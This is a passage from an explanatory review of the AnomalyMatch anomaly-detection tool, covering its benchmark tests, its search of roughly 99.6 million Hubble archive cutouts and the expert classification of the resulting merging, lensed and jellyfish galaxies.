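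Gómez and colleagues tried three sets of starting labels and ran each nine times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as which images go into each batch. The table gives the averages.

| Starting labels | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision in top 0.1% | Precision in top 1% | Anomalies in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 anomalies, 100 nominal | 0.87 | 0.12 | 33% | 20% | 30 |
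| 200 anomalies, 200 nominal | 0.91 | 0.17 | 40% | 25% | 39 |
| 6 anomalies, 394 nominal | 0.71 | 0.06 | 24% | 12% | 22 |

Gómez and colleagues point out that the set with six anomalies is the most realistic, and its results were by far the worst. Precision was 24% in the top 0.1% and 12% in the top 1%. The text of their paper mistakenly gives 32% and 19%, which are the averages of all three rows of the table.

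Of the two sets with 400 labels, the one with more anomalies had twice the precision in the top 1%. The third set, with 200 labels split evenly between anomalous and nominal images, also did better than the 400-label set with only six anomalies. Additional nominal labels evidently don't make up for a shortage of anomalies.

Results also varied from run to run. With six labelled anomalies, the standard deviation of AUPRC was 0.03, half the average of 0.06. A single real search could therefore do much better or worse than the average. Gómez and colleagues describe their study of random seeds as very minimal.

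Some of the network's apparent mistakes come from the official labels. Gómez and colleagues examined the worst disagreements, 112 official anomalies with scores below 0.2 and 82 official nominal images with scores above 0.95. Many of the 82 had vote shares just under 90%. One showed a polar-ring galaxy, in which a ring of stars and gas circles over the poles, and most astronomers would be happy to find one. The network also gave low scores to images with colour errors, which volunteers had called odd but an astronomer would rather skip.

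Other disagreements were real failures. The network missed ring galaxies and galaxies with two cores, and it gave high scores to some noisy pictures and to galaxies with a star in front of them. The true precision is probably higher than the value in the table, but it is hard to say by how much without expert labels.

The measured performance depends on the cut-off for counting a galaxy as an anomaly. Lochner and Bassett chose 90% to get a reliable set of anomalies, but called it pessimistic because an expert would surely also consider many galaxies with fewer votes anomalous. When Gómez and colleagues raised the cut-off to 95%, the same images contained only 289 anomalies, less than half as many as before. The top 2,000 images included 154 of them (53%).

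### The comparison with Astronomaly

Astronomaly, the only other tool in these tests, ranks galaxies by how unusual their measured shapes are and then adjusts the ranking to a user's ratings. Gómez and colleagues started AnomalyMatch with 200 labelled anomalies and 200 labelled nominal images, and compared its results with a curve that Lochner and Bassett had published for Astronomaly, rather than running Astronomaly themselves. AnomalyMatch found slightly fewer anomalies at the top of the list and more further down. Gómez and colleagues call the two tools comparable, which is fair for the list as a whole, but a person who had time to check only the first few hundred images would have found slightly more anomalies with Astronomaly.

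The two tools learned from different sets of labels. According to *Astronomaly*, its 200 labelled images were the ones that an outlier-detection program had ranked highest, whatever they showed, and not 200 known anomalies, as Gómez and colleagues describe them. Each image had a rating from 0 to 5 based on the volunteers' votes, which gave Astronomaly more detail to learn from than a yes or no. But AnomalyMatch started with 200 anomalies, more than a fifth of all those in the collection, and had 440 labels by its last cycle, so the comparison still seems to give AnomalyMatch an advantage. Lochner and Bassett also didn't publish how much their results varied between runs, so the small gap at the top of the list could be due to chance.

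A network pretrained on galaxy images might do better than either. *Practical galaxy morphology tools from deep supervised representation learning* (Walmsley et al., 2022) used a network already trained to recognise galaxy shapes. After the network was trained on several hundred new labels, all of its top 100 candidates were anomalies according to Galaxy Zoo 2 volunteers, while AnomalyMatch's top 100 contained at most 39. The two tests may have defined an anomaly differently, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. But Walmsley et al. found that pretraining on galaxies worked better than pretraining on ImageNet for identifying ring galaxies, one of the types AnomalyMatch missed. Gómez and colleagues suggest testing AnomalyMatch with weights trained on more relevant images, and this result is a good reason to do so.

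Independent researchers have not yet compared AnomalyMatch directly with other anomaly-detection tools. *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (Sreejith and Nichol, 2026) tested three tools, including Astronomaly, but deliberately left AnomalyMatch out. The three tools all work from measurements extracted by another program, whereas AnomalyMatch learns its own features from the images. If it had done better or worse, Sreejith and Nichol could not have told whether the features or the use of the person's labels was responsible. They also found that the tool that did best on one dataset came last on the other, so a comparison on a single dataset wouldn't settle much. *The promise of self-supervised and active learning for Strong Lens discovery* (2026), which applied Astronomaly to gravitational lenses, also leaves a direct comparison with AnomalyMatch to future work.

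### How many labels and how much training

Gómez and colleagues used miniImageNet again to find out how many labels AnomalyMatch needs. They varied the total number of starting labels while keeping anomalies at 1% of them.

| Starting labels | Labels added per cycle | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision in top 0.1% | Precision in top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 anomaly, 99 nominal | 10 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 59% | 42% |
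| 5 anomalies, 495 nominal | 20 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 100% | 70% |
| 10 anomalies, 990 nominal | 40 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 100% | 72% |

In the new table, the smallest set has 59% precision in the top 0.1%. According to the text, all three sets had perfect precision there, which was true of the May 2025 results. The new numbers also weaken the claim that the label count makes little difference. Going from five labelled anomalies to ten changed hardly anything, but going from one to five more than doubled AUPRC. AUROC rose by only 0.03 over that step, which shows how little it can reflect a large change at the top of the list.

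The table shows that five examples are nearly as good as ten for a kind of object that probably appeared in the network's pre-training data. This is narrower than the conclusion of Gómez and colleagues that scarce labels are not a major limitation in practice. In the Galaxy Zoo test, six examples gave much worse results than 100 or 200.

The text and the new table also disagree about training length. In the text, performance peaks at about 100 steps per cycle, as it did in the May 2025 version. In the table, 50 steps does best, with an AUPRC of 0.81 and a top-1% precision of 75%. These fall to 0.76 and 70% at 100 steps, and to 0.73 and 68% at both 250 and 500. Fifty was the shortest length tested, so the best length might be shorter still. The table gives no spread between repeated runs, so the difference between 50 and 100 could be noise, but neither version gives a reason to train for more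 than about 100 steps. Gómez and colleagues attribute the decline with longer training to overfitting on the first few labels.

The May 2025 version also tested the labelling loop, an experiment missing from the accepted version. The loop raised top-1% precision from 66% with the starting labels alone to 72%. This gain is modest, though the loop may matter more when the starting labels cover only one of many kinds of anomaly. When Gómez and colleagues trained a new network from scratch on the same total number of labels, precision reached 75%, so the loop's labels were slightly more useful for training from scratch than for continued training. None of the experiments trains the same network without the unlabelled images, so it is unclear how much of AnomalyMatch's performance comes from semi-supervised learning and how much from pre-training.

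### From a test collection to an archive

The precision figures are hard to compare because anomalies are much more common in some collections than in others. Dividing precision by the share of anomalies gives a fairer comparison, since it shows how many times better the ranking is than picking images at random.

| Test | Share of anomalies | Precision in top 1% | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
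| miniImageNet | 1% | 76% | about 76 times |
| GalaxyMNIST | 25% | 94% | 3.8 times |
| Galaxy Zoo 2, 200 labelled anomalies | 1.2% | 25% | about 21 times |
| Galaxy Zoo 2, 6 labelled anomalies | 1.5% | 12% | about 8 times |

(The two Galaxy Zoo shares differ because labelled images leave the ranking. With 200 of the 924 anomalies already labelled, only about 720 remain among some 61,000 images.)

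GalaxyMNIST has the highest precision but the smallest improvement over chance. A random selection from it is already 25% anomalies, so even a perfect ranking could be only four times better than chance. Galaxy Zoo's 25% precision was much harder to achieve than GalaxyMNIST's 94%.

Anomalies are far rarer in an archive than in any of these collections, which lowers precision. Cheng, Koblischke and Bovy (2026) calculated the effect for Hubble images in *Identifying Scientifically Interesting Galaxies with Vision-Language Models*. They had a different kind of AI model score 20,000 cutouts, including 167 of the anomalies from the AnomalyMatch search. With one known anomaly per 120 images, the model's selection had a precision of 7.8%. They then calculated the results for ten times as many other images, or one anomaly per 1,200, and precision fell to 0.84%. The selection still contained 98.2%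 of the anomalies, but it grew from 2,095 to 19,474 images. For a person with time to inspect only 2,000, the same increase would lower completeness from 97.6% to 45.6%.

The same arithmetic applies to AnomalyMatch's best Galaxy Zoo result. The top 1% was about 610 images, of which roughly 150 were anomalies (21% of all anomalies in the set) and 460 were nominal (0.76% of all nominal images). At the same rates, the top of the list for a collection of 100 million images with 10,000 anomalies would contain about 2,100 anomalies and 760,000 nominal images, a precision of about 0.3%.

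For the Hubble search, however, people inspected only the 5,000 highest-scoring cutouts, or the top 0.005%. Precision should be higher there, just as it rose from 25% in the top 1% of the Galaxy Zoo images to 40% in the top 0.1%. But the top 0.005% is only three images in the Galaxy Zoo collection and less than one in GalaxyMNIST, so these collections are too small to show what precision to expect in the top 5,000 of a ranking of 100 million images.

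## The search of the Hubble archive, from 99.6 million cutouts to 1,339 images

*Harnessing the Hubble Space Telescope Archives* (O'Ryan, Merín and colleagues, 2023) used a neural network called Zoobot to search the Hubble cutouts for interacting galaxies. AnomalyMatch later searched the same cutouts, and their quirks explain much of what it could and couldn't find.

### From Hubble's observations to the cutouts

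O'Ryan and colleagues used images taken with one camera, the Wide Field Channel of Hubble's Advanced Camera for Surveys (ACS/WFC), and one filter, F814W, which lets through deep red and near-infrared light. They chose F814W because it had the most finished images, 9,527 compared with about 6,000 for the filter with the next most. Hubble's standard software makes each finished image by combining several exposures, subtracting the glow of the sky and removing the marks left by cosmic rays.

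Using one filter kept the cutouts uniform but made them greyscale. Colour would have been possible for only a small part of the collection. Only 6.1% of the interacting galaxies that the 2023 search found had measurements in all three filters the team combined into colour pictures.

The positions of the cutouts came from the Hubble Source Catalogue, a master list of objects in Hubble images. *Version 1 of the Hubble Source Catalog* (Whitmore, Allam and colleagues, 2016) describes how it is made. Each time Hubble visits a field, software adds the images from the different filters to make one deeper image. A program called Source Extractor then lists the patches of light that stand out from the background, usually by at least three times the noise. Further software compares the lists from different visits, so that a star Hubble saw on ten visits should get only one entry.

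O'Ryan and colleagues took version 3.1 of this catalogue and kept only the sources marked "extended", which are wider than a single point of light. They then cut out a square of the matching image around each source. They report 126 million sources, while O'Ryan and Gómez report 99.6 million cutouts from the same study and do not explain the difference.

### What "the entire archive" leaves out

The search was much narrower than its descriptions suggest. O'Ryan and Gómez describe it as a search of the entire Hubble Legacy Archive, and NASA refers to a 35-year archive, but AnomalyMatch searched images from only one combination of detector and filter. Even the first version of the Hubble Source Catalogue drew on 112 combinations. The search included no images from the Wide Field Planetary Camera 2, which spent 16 years on the telescope, or from the newer Wide Field Camera 3.

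It also had no sources from recent observations. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs Hubble's science operations, says on its page *Version 3.1 of the Hubble Source Catalog* that the catalogue includes data from this camera that were public by 1 October 2017. STScI's *Hubble Legacy Archive* gives the same date for the end of the archive itself. Astronauts installed ACS in 2002, so the sources come from about 15 years of observations, not the more than two decades incorrectly stated in Astrobites' *1,339 of These Are Not Like the Others*, a summary for students. The catalogue also omits about 30% of the images from Hubble's three main cameras, for reasons such as poor quality or a moving target.

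The missing years would be worth searching. STScI's *Version 4 of the Hubble Source Catalog*, released in June 2026, adds eight years of observations and has 37% more ACS/WFC images than version 3.

### A telescope that points at chosen targets

Hubble mostly photographs targets that astronomers have requested, whereas a survey telescope photographs large areas of sky regardless of what they contain. The images in the first version of the catalogue covered only about 0.1% of the sky. Exposure times ranged from less than a second to about a week. O'Ryan and colleagues found that their interacting galaxies were concentrated in a few well-studied fields, including COSMOS and GOODS, two deep surveys of distant galaxies.

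An anomaly in these images is therefore either an astronomer's intended target or an object that happened to lie in the same field. Somebody probably already knew about the intended targets. Chance discoveries are much more likely for background galaxies than for edge-on planet-forming disks. O'Ryan and Gómez point out that Hubble rarely photographs these disks by accident.

The number of finds also cannot show how common each type of object is, because astronomers choose where to point Hubble. They often choose massive galaxy clusters, where jellyfish galaxies and the largest lensed arcs occur, so the archive probably contains more of both than a random patch of sky of the same size would. Exposure times vary too, and a faint tail of stars visible in a long exposure may be invisible in a short one.

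### Shredded galaxies, star fields and narrow views

Source Extractor often splits a large galaxy into several sources in the catalogue, for instance by listing each bright clump in a spiral arm separately. Astronomers call this shredding. Each source gets its own cutout, so the same galaxy appears several times, slightly off-centre in a different direction each time. O'Ryan and Gómez found that the largest galaxies could appear up to five times, and a minority of smaller, more distant ones up to three times.

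Repeats can also occur without shredding. A cutout centred on an ordinary galaxy may have a merger in its corner, and Zoobot gave such cutouts high scores because it had learned to detect interacting galaxies anywhere in the picture. AnomalyMatch also scores the whole picture, so it should do the same. The catalogue also lists some objects twice, because its software sometimes fails to match detections of one object from different visits. STScI's *Hubble Source Catalog (Version 3) Frequently Asked Questions* calls this "doubling".

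Repeats take up places near the top of the ranking that could have gone to other objects. In the 2023 search, the 195,688 sources that Zoobot scored at 0.95 or higher came from only about 55,000 separate objects, or 3.6 sources per object. The catalogue has its own system for grouping detections, but O'Ryan and colleagues preferred to remove repeats after classifying the images. They worried that grouping sources beforehand would remove one of two colliding galaxies or hide that a merging galaxy has two cores.

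Dense star fields cause the opposite problem, because Source Extractor can blend many stars into a single "extended" source. STScI improved how the program handles bright backgrounds for version 3, but O'Ryan and Gómez still found many such fields, especially in images of the Andromeda galaxy, the Magellanic Clouds and globular clusters (dense balls of old stars). A large number of the cutouts show only stars, although Astrobites describes the collection as 99.6 million images of galaxies.

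Zoobot at first gave many of these star fields very high scores, so the team added 1,250 of them to its training set as examples of what to ignore. O'Ryan and Gómez took the same approach with AnomalyMatch, labelling star fields as nominal. AnomalyMatch gave most star fields scores near zero, although a few still reached the top of the ranking.

The cutouts are too small for some nearby galaxies. At the distance of a galaxy whose light has travelled for five billion years, a 7.5-arcsecond cutout spans about 150,000 light-years, enough to fit the Milky Way. For a galaxy whose light has travelled for 700 million years, it spans only about 24,000 light-years. The cutout then shows a patch of the galaxy with little recognisable structure, and AnomalyMatch tends to give it a low score. The search must have missed some nearby anomalies for this reason, even if they look striking in a wider image.

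AnomalyMatch can find an unusual object from a partial view if the cutout includes the strange part. It gave high scores to some cutouts that showed a merger's distorted stars and gas but not the whole system. It also picked out arcs around galaxy clusters when only part of the arc was in the cutout. O'Ryan and Gómez could see the rest of these objects in ESASky, an online viewer that shows the surrounding sky.

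Faint features are harder to recover. The team converted each image to greyscale with a linear scale, in which equal steps in brightness become equal steps of grey. A greyscale JPEG has only 256 levels, so anything barely brighter than the sky is limited to a few of them, and compression can blur the small differences that remain. O'Ryan and Gómez acknowledge that they did not optimise the cutouts for faint features and may therefore have missed jellyfish galaxies, whose tails are often dim. A better network could not recover detail that is no longer in the file.

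### How three disks became 375 anomalies

The original plan was to find more edge-on planet-forming disks. O'Ryan had come across nine of them while checking candidates for the 2023 catalogue, which gave some reason to look for more. These disks have a dark lane of dust between two bright lobes, so they look like a hamburger or a butterfly, and O'Ryan and Gómez expected a network to recognise this shape easily.

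To choose the first nominal images, O'Ryan and Gómez looked through random cutouts and picked single galaxies, star fields and images with faults.

Soon after the labelling loop began, the network ranked other odd shapes highly, including mergers, gravitational lenses and lensed quasars (very bright galaxy cores whose light a lens has split into several points). O'Ryan and Gómez labelled these as anomalies rather than labelling them nominal and continuing to look for disks, partly because they found them interesting and partly because the archive was a poor place to look for disks. Astronomers often observe disks at other wavelengths or with Hubble's older camera, and many disks are too small for Hubble to show clearly. The search found no disks that were missing from the literature.

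| Training set | Anomalies | Nominal images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 edge-on disks | 128 | 131 |
| At the end | 375, including 178 mergers and 63 lenses | 1,025 | 1,400 |

The added nominal images were largely ordinary objects and image faults that the network had ranked too high. O'Ryan and Gómez made sure no object appeared in the training set more than once. Several cutouts of one shredded galaxy would have given it extra weight. At this stage, they sorted the anomalies by shape alone, without looking them up in the literature.

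Three labelled anomalies were enough to start the search, but the network that ranked the archive had trained on 375. The search is therefore weaker evidence for learning from a few labels than its starting point suggests. In the Galaxy Zoo tests, AnomalyMatch did far better with 200 labelled anomalies than with six, and the final Hubble network was closer to the 200-anomaly case. O'Ryan and Gómez were also still developing the software while they collected the labels, so the search did not test a finished tool.

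The change of target also influenced the results. Mergers made up 47% of both the labelled anomalies and the final 1,339 images. The exact match is probably a coincidence, but a network trained on so many mergers will tend to rank them highly. O'Ryan and Gómez say that in future searches they would label unwanted types, such as mergers, as nominal to concentrate on rarer ones.

### Which parts of an image affected the score

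To check that the network had not learned accidental features of the images, O'Ryan and Gómez mapped SHAP values, which estimate how much each pixel raised or lowered the score. The method comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among its members.

For example, suppose an image has only two parts, an arc and a galaxy. The network gives it a score of 0.1 when both parts are hidden, 0.5 when only the arc is visible, 0.2 when only the galaxy is visible, and 0.9 when both are visible. The arc adds 0.4 to the score if it appears first and 0.7 if it appears after the galaxy, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.55. The galaxy adds 0.1 if it appears first and 0.4 if it appears second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The pixels of a real cutout can appear in far too many orders to try them all, so software has to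 estimate the values.

O'Ryan and Gómez show maps for five images. In three real anomalies, the highest values lay on the arc of a lens, the distorted outskirts of a merger and the butterfly shape of a disk. The fourth image was a spiral galaxy that the network wrongly scored highly. The high values covered its bright core and a loose outer arm that stretched towards a small neighbour, as the tail of a merging galaxy might. The fifth was a star field with a low score, and most of the crowded area pushed the score down.

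O'Ryan and Gómez conclude that the network bases its scores on the objects in an image. The maps fit this, but five images out of 99.6 million are very little evidence, and the researchers did not pick them at random. Most cutouts also contain little besides the object, so a map that highlights it is not very surprising. The lens is a better example, because the network relied mainly on the arc and not on the much more ordinary galaxy inside it. The map of the false positive suggests a specific weakness that a user could correct by labelling more spirals. A stronger test would hide the highlighted parts of several hundred randomly chosen images and measure how far the scores fell.

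### Machine time and human time

O'Ryan and Gómez ran the search on ESA Datalabs, where users can run programs on the agency's archives without downloading them. The Hubble collection there is about 100 terabytes. In the 2023 project, O'Ryan and colleagues could make about 10,000 cutouts on the platform in the time it would have taken to download one file. They also replaced the standard check for whether a source lay inside an image, which took half a second, with one that took six millionths of a second. Checking 126 million sources once each takes about 13 minutes with the new method instead of two years.

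The final training run took less than four hours on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. It used the 1,400 labelled images and about 99,000 unlabelled ones, which were 0.1% of the collection. If one cutout in 10,000 shows an anomaly, the unlabelled images contained about ten anomalies.

The program then scored all the cutouts in two and a half days without human intervention, at about 460 images per second. The cutouts were stored in roughly 1,000 files of about 100,000 images each, so it processed one file every three and a half minutes. Most of the time was spent loading images into memory, so a faster GPU alone would have made little difference.

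ESA/Hubble says that the team sifted through the images in two and a half days, but this is only the time the computer took to score them. It doesn't include the human work or the making of the cutouts, which was part of a project that took three months from the first cutout to Zoobot's last prediction. O'Ryan and Gómez do not report how long the labelling and final inspection took, or how many rounds of training they needed.

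Inspecting the images could easily have taken longer than scoring the cutouts. O'Ryan classified all 1,339 final images and looked for earlier work on each object. At five minutes per object, that would be about 110 hours, compared with 60 hours for the computer's scoring. The search was still much quicker than looking at every cutout, but a similar one would need more than the two and a half days that the scoring took.

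### The top 5,000 images

AnomalyMatch gave nearly all the cutouts scores close to zero, judging by a random sample of about 500,000. O'Ryan and Gómez do not say why they took the 5,000 highest-scoring cutouts, though one person could manage to check that many.

Next, they looked up each image's position in the Hubble Source Catalogue and merged images within 10 arcseconds of each other. This reduced the top 5,000 images to 1,339, or one for every 3.7 on average, almost the same ratio as in the 2023 search. The repeats came mostly from shredding and overlapping cutouts.

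Ten arcseconds is a generous limit, chosen in light of earlier experience. In 2023, O'Ryan and colleagues first tried 1.5 arcseconds, but many repeats remained, so they increased the limit to 5. The cutouts are squares 7.5 arcseconds wide, so two can overlap at a corner when their centres are up to 10.6 arcseconds apart. A limit of 10 therefore catches nearly every pair that could show the same object.

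However, it can also merge different objects. O'Ryan and Gómez thought it unlikely that two anomalies would lie so close together. That is reasonable for most of the sky, but less so in a galaxy cluster, where several lensed arcs or disturbed galaxies can lie within a small area. Two colliding galaxies also count as one entry. The figure of 1,339 is best understood as a count of places on the sky, some of which may contain more than one anomaly.

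Some of the 1,339 images were probably also in the network's training set. O'Ryan and Gómez ranked the whole collection and do not mention removing the training images. The lensed quasars suggest that the training images stayed in, because O'Ryan and Gómez added one quasar to the training set, found four more, and list five in the results. If all 375 labelled anomalies stayed in the ranking and scored highly, they could account for up to 28% of the final list. They would still be real anomalies, but a person had already picked them out, and including them would make the network look more precise than it would on images it had not trained on.

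Many more anomalies must lie below number 5,000 on the list, because O'Ryan judged only about 12% of the 1,339 images to be ordinary. The 2023 catalogue gives an idea of how many. It contains 21,926 interacting systems from the same set of cutouts, of which O'Ryan and colleagues estimate that about 3% are mistakes. Even if every one of the 1,339 images had shown a different interacting system, the list would have included only about 6% of that number.

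## Expert inspection: merging, stripped and ring-shaped galaxies

An anomaly score does not identify the object in an image, so O'Ryan sorted the 1,339 images into types by eye. ESA/Hubble says that O'Ryan and Gómez both inspected the highest-scoring sources, but in their paper they name only O'Ryan as the classifier. Both accounts could be true if Gómez helped inspect those sources and O'Ryan alone assigned the types.

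### One astronomer, one image and the literature

O'Ryan started from the greyscale cutout and then looked for earlier work. In SIMBAD, a database that links astronomical objects to the papers that mention them, O'Ryan could search for papers on any source within 3 arcseconds. O'Ryan could also view the object's surroundings in ESASky. If a paper described the object, O'Ryan could use it to confirm or reject a first impression. Otherwise O'Ryan judged the object by its shape, using identified objects as a guide.

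O'Ryan and Gómez took no spectra and measured no distances. A spectrum shows an object's light spread out by wavelength, and astronomers can use it to work out how far away a galaxy is, how its gas moves and what makes the gas glow. In the notes to their public catalogue, O'Ryan and Gómez call every object without earlier literature a candidate. Astrobites also warns that the labels need follow-up observations.

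Only one astronomer classified the galaxies, so it is unknown how often a second would have chosen a different label. A later search by Sreejith and Nichol gives some idea. Sreejith sorted 799 unusual galaxies from ESA's Euclid space telescope, then went through them again with Nichol. They kept all 270 merging or interacting galaxies and 197 of 214 ring galaxies (92%), but only 52 of 66 jellyfish-like galaxies (79%) and 7 of 12 collisional rings (58%). Sreejith took part in both rounds, so two astronomers working independently might have disagreed more.

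The table gives O'Ryan's full classification. "Referenced" objects are those that O'Ryan found in earlier literature.

| Class | Found | Referenced |
|---|---|---|
| Merging galaxy | 629 | 212 |
| Odd galaxy | 164 | 60 |
| Nominal galaxy (false positive) | 163 | 60 |
| Gravitational lens | 140 | 54 |
| Unknown morphology | 43 | 0 |
| Overlapping galaxy | 39 | 26 |
| Gravitational arc | 39 | 19 |
| Jellyfish galaxy | 35 | 17 |
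| High-redshift galaxy | 28 | 7 |
| Galaxy hosting a jet | 13 | 5 |
| Ring galaxy | 12 | 5 |
| Clumpy galaxy | 11 | 5 |
| Galaxy hosting an active nucleus | 8 | 4 |
| Lensed quasar | 5 | 5 |
| Collisional ring galaxy | 2 | 0 |
| Edge-on planet-forming disk | 2 | 2 |
| Galaxy hosting a supernova | 2 | 2 |
| Submillimetre galaxy | 1 | 1 |

The classes add up to 1,336, three short of 1,339. The public catalogue's notes also differ from the table, listing 37 jellyfish galaxies instead of 35 and 43 odd galaxies instead of 164. The 43 is probably a mistake, since it matches the number of unknown objects. With 164 odd galaxies, the classes in the notes would add up to 1,175, one short of the total given there.

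The labels for the supernovae (exploding stars) and the submillimetre galaxy come from earlier papers. A submillimetre galaxy is so dusty that much of its light emerges at wavelengths just under a millimetre, which a single deep-red image cannot show.

### Telling a merger from its look-alikes

When two galaxies pass close to each other, each pulls harder on the other's near side than on its far side. This difference stretches their disks and flings out long tails of stars and gas. The galaxies lose energy in the encounter, fall back together and eventually combine. ESA/Hubble's *An anomaly from Hubble's archive* (2026) shows one of the new finds, the Eridanus group, in which a bluish galaxy has become a long, curled bar that bends around a reddish neighbour. ESA/Hubble expects the group to become a single galaxy, most likely an elliptical one.

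O'Ryan and Gómez count any interacting system as a merger and look for tidal features such as tails. This favours galaxies that have already passed each other, because a pair approaching for the first time has no tails yet. Many of the 629 mergers show only one very disturbed galaxy, which may be what remains after two have combined.

If a cutout shows two bright cores 3 arcseconds apart in one patch of light, they could belong to merging galaxies, unrelated galaxies along the same line of sight, or a single disk with bright clumps.

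Tails or a badly distorted disk suggest a merger, while two smooth disks, one in front of the other, suggest an overlapping pair. O'Ryan classified 39 systems as overlapping pairs. These are valuable because astronomers can measure the front galaxy's dust by how much it dims the light from the galaxy behind, without knowing the dust's temperature.

Several extra cores suggest a clumpy galaxy, especially if they lie along intact spiral arms, which a merger would have destroyed. Clumpy galaxies are rich in gas, which collapses under its own gravity into huge knots of new stars. O'Ryan found 11 clumpy galaxies.

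A spectrum of each core would show whether the two lie at the same distance. It gives the redshift, z, the fraction by which the expansion of the universe has stretched the light on its way to Earth. Fuentealba-Fuentes, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Extragalactic VIsible Legacy Survey (DEVILS)*, describe the usual test for a close pair. The galaxies must appear within 65,000 to 160,000 light-years of each other, depending on the study, and their speeds along the line of sight must differ by less than 500 kilometres per second. The speed difference follows from the redshifts:

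Δv ≈ c · (z₂ − z₁) / (1 + z₁)

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If two cores 3 arcseconds apart have redshifts of 0.500 and 0.502, their projected separation is about 60,000 light-years and their speeds differ by 400 kilometres per second. The pair passes both tests and, if it also has tails, is almost certainly a merger.

If the second redshift is 0.530, the velocity difference is 6,000 kilometres per second, much more than is normal between neighbouring galaxies. Most of it must come from the expansion of the universe, which puts the second galaxy roughly 200 million light-years behind the first.

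Redshifts estimated from a galaxy's colours are too rough for this test. An error of only 1% in 1 + z amounts to 3,000 kilometres per second, six times the limit.

Even two precise redshifts could not rule out a clumpy disk, because clumps on opposite sides of a rotating galaxy can also differ in speed by a few hundred kilometres per second. Astronomers would need to map speeds across the whole object. A rotating disk should show a smooth change from one side to the other, while a merger usually shows a more irregular pattern.

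A chance alignment of galaxies can look convincingly like an interaction. ESA's *Cosmic optical illusions in Ursa Major* (2015) describes two galaxies, PGC 37639 and PGC 101374, that seem to be joined by a bright blue stream but have no physical connection. PGC 37639 is somewhat closer to Earth.

In the 2023 search of the same cutouts, O'Ryan and colleagues estimated that about 25% of the highest-scoring sources were chance pairs. They removed most of these by appearance, because only 3,037 of the 21,926 systems in their final catalogue had a published redshift.

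They also noted that distant clumpy galaxies often look like mergers. Light that reaches Hubble's F814W filter from a galaxy at redshift 2 started out at about 270 nanometres, in the ultraviolet. Young stars emit most of the light at that wavelength, so a few patches of new stars in one galaxy can look like several galaxies colliding.

Shape measurements might seem a good way to check O'Ryan's eye. Asymmetry, for example, compares an image with a copy rotated by 180 degrees:

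A = Σ|I − I₁₈₀| / Σ|I| − A_background

I is the brightness of each pixel, I₁₈₀ is its brightness in the rotated copy, and the last term corrects for noise in the sky. For example, a row of three pixels with brightness 1, 5 and 3 becomes 3, 5 and 1 when rotated. The differences add up to 4 and the total brightness is 9, so the asymmetry is 0.44 before the noise correction, compared with zero for a perfectly symmetrical galaxy.

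However, Fuentealba-Fuentes and colleagues found relatively little overlap between the mergers identified by these measurements and those identified by eye. They compared the two methods on 7,006 galaxies that Hubble had photographed with the same camera and filter as the AnomalyMatch cutouts. Cotter (2026) found in *Performance of morphological classifiers for galaxy mergers* that shape measurements worked only for galaxies that had not yet combined. Such measurements would therefore be a poor check on the late-stage mergers that O'Ryan's method tends to select.

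People also have trouble identifying late-stage mergers. For *A post-merger enhancement only in star-forming Type 2 Seyfert galaxies* (2024), two astronomers tried to pick out recently merged galaxies in simulated images. Removing the noise and sky background did not significantly improve their accuracy. It is unclear whether the astronomers or unrealistic simulations were at fault.

This is a bigger concern for the completeness of the search than for O'Ryan's 629 mergers, because a galaxy without visible tails or distortion would probably not have ranked near the top. *Galaxy merger challenge* (2024) warns that labels for real mergers tend to favour the most conspicuous cases. Most of the 629 are probably real, but the single disturbed galaxies are less certain than the pairs with obvious tails.

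AI models could now provide a second opinion. *Vision-Language Model Ensembles Achieve Human-Expert Accuracy for Galaxy Merger Classification* (2026) used general-purpose models that handle both images and text. Running such models on the 629 images would at least show which ones are contentious.

One of the released images needs that kind of check. It shows an oval galaxy in the constellation Pictor with a thin beam of light across its centre and a small arc just below the core. In its caption, ESA/Hubble attributes the beam to a merger and says the arc could be either the merger's second galaxy or the lensed image of a more distant one. NASA, apparently describing the same object, calls it an edge-on spiral with a small background spiral below its core.

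ESA/Hubble's *Astrophysical anomalies from Hubble's archive* (2026), the caption to a collage of six finds, lists three lenses and one merger. The titles of the individual images identify two lenses and two mergers, so the caption may count the Pictor galaxy as a lens rather than a merger.

### Galaxies that lose their gas

A galaxy falling through the hot, thin gas of a cluster meets a headwind with a pressure of

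P = ρv²

where ρ is the density of the cluster's gas and v is the galaxy's speed. Doubling the speed quadruples the pressure. Where this pressure is stronger than the galaxy's gravitational hold on its own gas, the gas streams out behind the galaxy. The stars stay where they are, because they are far too dense for the wind to move. Astronomers call this ram-pressure stripping.

According to *Fishing for Jellyfish Galaxies* (Bellhouse, Jaffé and colleagues, 2026), when a galaxy is being stripped of its gas, its front edge is compressed, clumps of new stars form in its tail, and star formation rises for a while. If the galaxy loses all its gas, star formation stops. Jellyfish galaxies are the most extreme cases of stripping.

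O'Ryan labelled a galaxy a jellyfish only if it lay in a cluster and had a bow shock (a compressed edge facing the direction of travel). Thirty-five galaxies met both conditions. The usual mistake is to take a tidal tail for one produced by stripping. In a trial run for Bellhouse and colleagues' project, volunteers reliably recognised disturbed galaxies but had trouble telling whether a merger or stripping was responsible. Bellhouse and colleagues add that ordinary images are often not enough to tell the two apart.

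Searching for stripped galaxies only in clusters excludes many false candidates. Bellhouse and colleagues cite earlier work in which mergers made up about 10% of the candidates experts had picked out by eye in clusters. Outside clusters, about 70% of such candidates had some cause other than stripping. *Stellar Bars in Jellyfish Galaxies* (2025) reports that spectroscopy confirmed nearly 90% of the candidates in one survey, though this probably reflects the same observations as the 10% figure.

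At that rate, 31 or 32 of O'Ryan's 35 would be real. This estimate may be too high, because the survey's galaxies were relatively nearby and easier to see in detail. Sreejith and Nichol rejected a fifth of their candidates on a second look, but their class was broader and did not require a galaxy to be in a cluster.

The strict test also leaves out many stripped galaxies. *The SAMI Galaxy Survey* (2026) cites a comparison sample in which three out of four star-forming cluster galaxies looked undisturbed in ordinary images but were losing some gas.

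### Two kinds of ring

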